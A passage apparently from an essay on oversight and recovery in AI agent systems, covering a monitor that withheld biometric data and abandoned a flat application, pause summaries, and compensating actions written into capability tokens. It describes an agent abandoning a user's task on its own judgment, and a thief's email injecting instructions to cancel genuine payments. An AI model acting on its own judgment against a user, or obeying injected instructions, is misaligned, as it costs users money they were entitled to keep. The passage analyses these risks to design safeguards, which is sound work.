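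Bhatia and Neuman call this a systemic failure. A person in the same position could have negotiated, complained to a manager or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. They are right about the outcome, but the monitor's two decisions should be judged separately. Withholding the biometric data was correct, because the user had not agreed to send it, but abandoning the application was wrong, because nothing showed that the user would rather lose the deposit than argue with the agency. A test that counts only blocked violations would score both decisions as correct, so it should also record what the user lost.

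Bhatia and Neuman propose pausing before any irreversible loss and showing the user a short summary of what is complete, what is pending and what nobody can undo. Audit logs can't replace this summary because they are meant for investigators months later. Bhatia and Neuman have no solution for cases where the user is asleep when the summary arrives.

Giving users the choice creates a further risk. A dishonest agency could take the deposit first and then demand the biometric data, knowing that many people would hand it over to avoid losing the deposit. The assistant could reduce this risk by getting a list of the required documents before paying. The summary could then show that the agency had changed its demands.

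### Remedies written into tokens

Some losses can be reversed if the system plans for them. Database designers have long used a pattern called Sagas, which pairs each step of a job with a compensating action to run if a later step fails. For example, cancelling a booking compensates for making it. Recent agent systems keep these pairs in the plan for the job. Bhatia and Neuman point out that the letting agency's agent receives only a token, not the user's plan. They would therefore write the compensating action into the token when it is issued, so that a token allowing an agent to reserve money would also allow it to release the money.

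The main token formats, including Macaroons, don't record a remedy for a failed check, and no token can recover a deposit that the user has already forfeited. Telling every agent in a chain that the job has been cancelled is hard for the same reason that revoking their tokens is. Retrying isn't safe, because an agent may write a slightly different request the second time. It is also unsettled which company would be legally responsible for carrying out the remedy.

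An attacker can also misuse a remedy. If the accounts agent's token lets it cancel payments, a thief's email could get it to cancel genuine ones. The remedy therefore needs its own limits, such as a rule that refunds go only to the account that made the payment.

Bhatia and Neuman worry that reliable recovery would weaken the checks that come before it. If mistakes are very easy to undo, a developer may lower the threshold for intent so that the agent interrupts users less often. They compare this to the disputed theory that seat belts lead people to drive less carefully, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured the effect in agents. Lowering the threshold can be justified, since by the rule above a smaller loss warrants fewer interruptions. The danger is that the developer benefits from a smoother product while somebody else is harmed by the failures.

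To counter this, they want every use of a remedy to be recorded permanently against the reputation of the agent that caused the failure, much as aviation safety programmes record near misses. But many of those programmes protect people who report near misses from punishment. A company that expected a lasting penalty for each recovery might avoid starting recoveries and leave the user with the loss.
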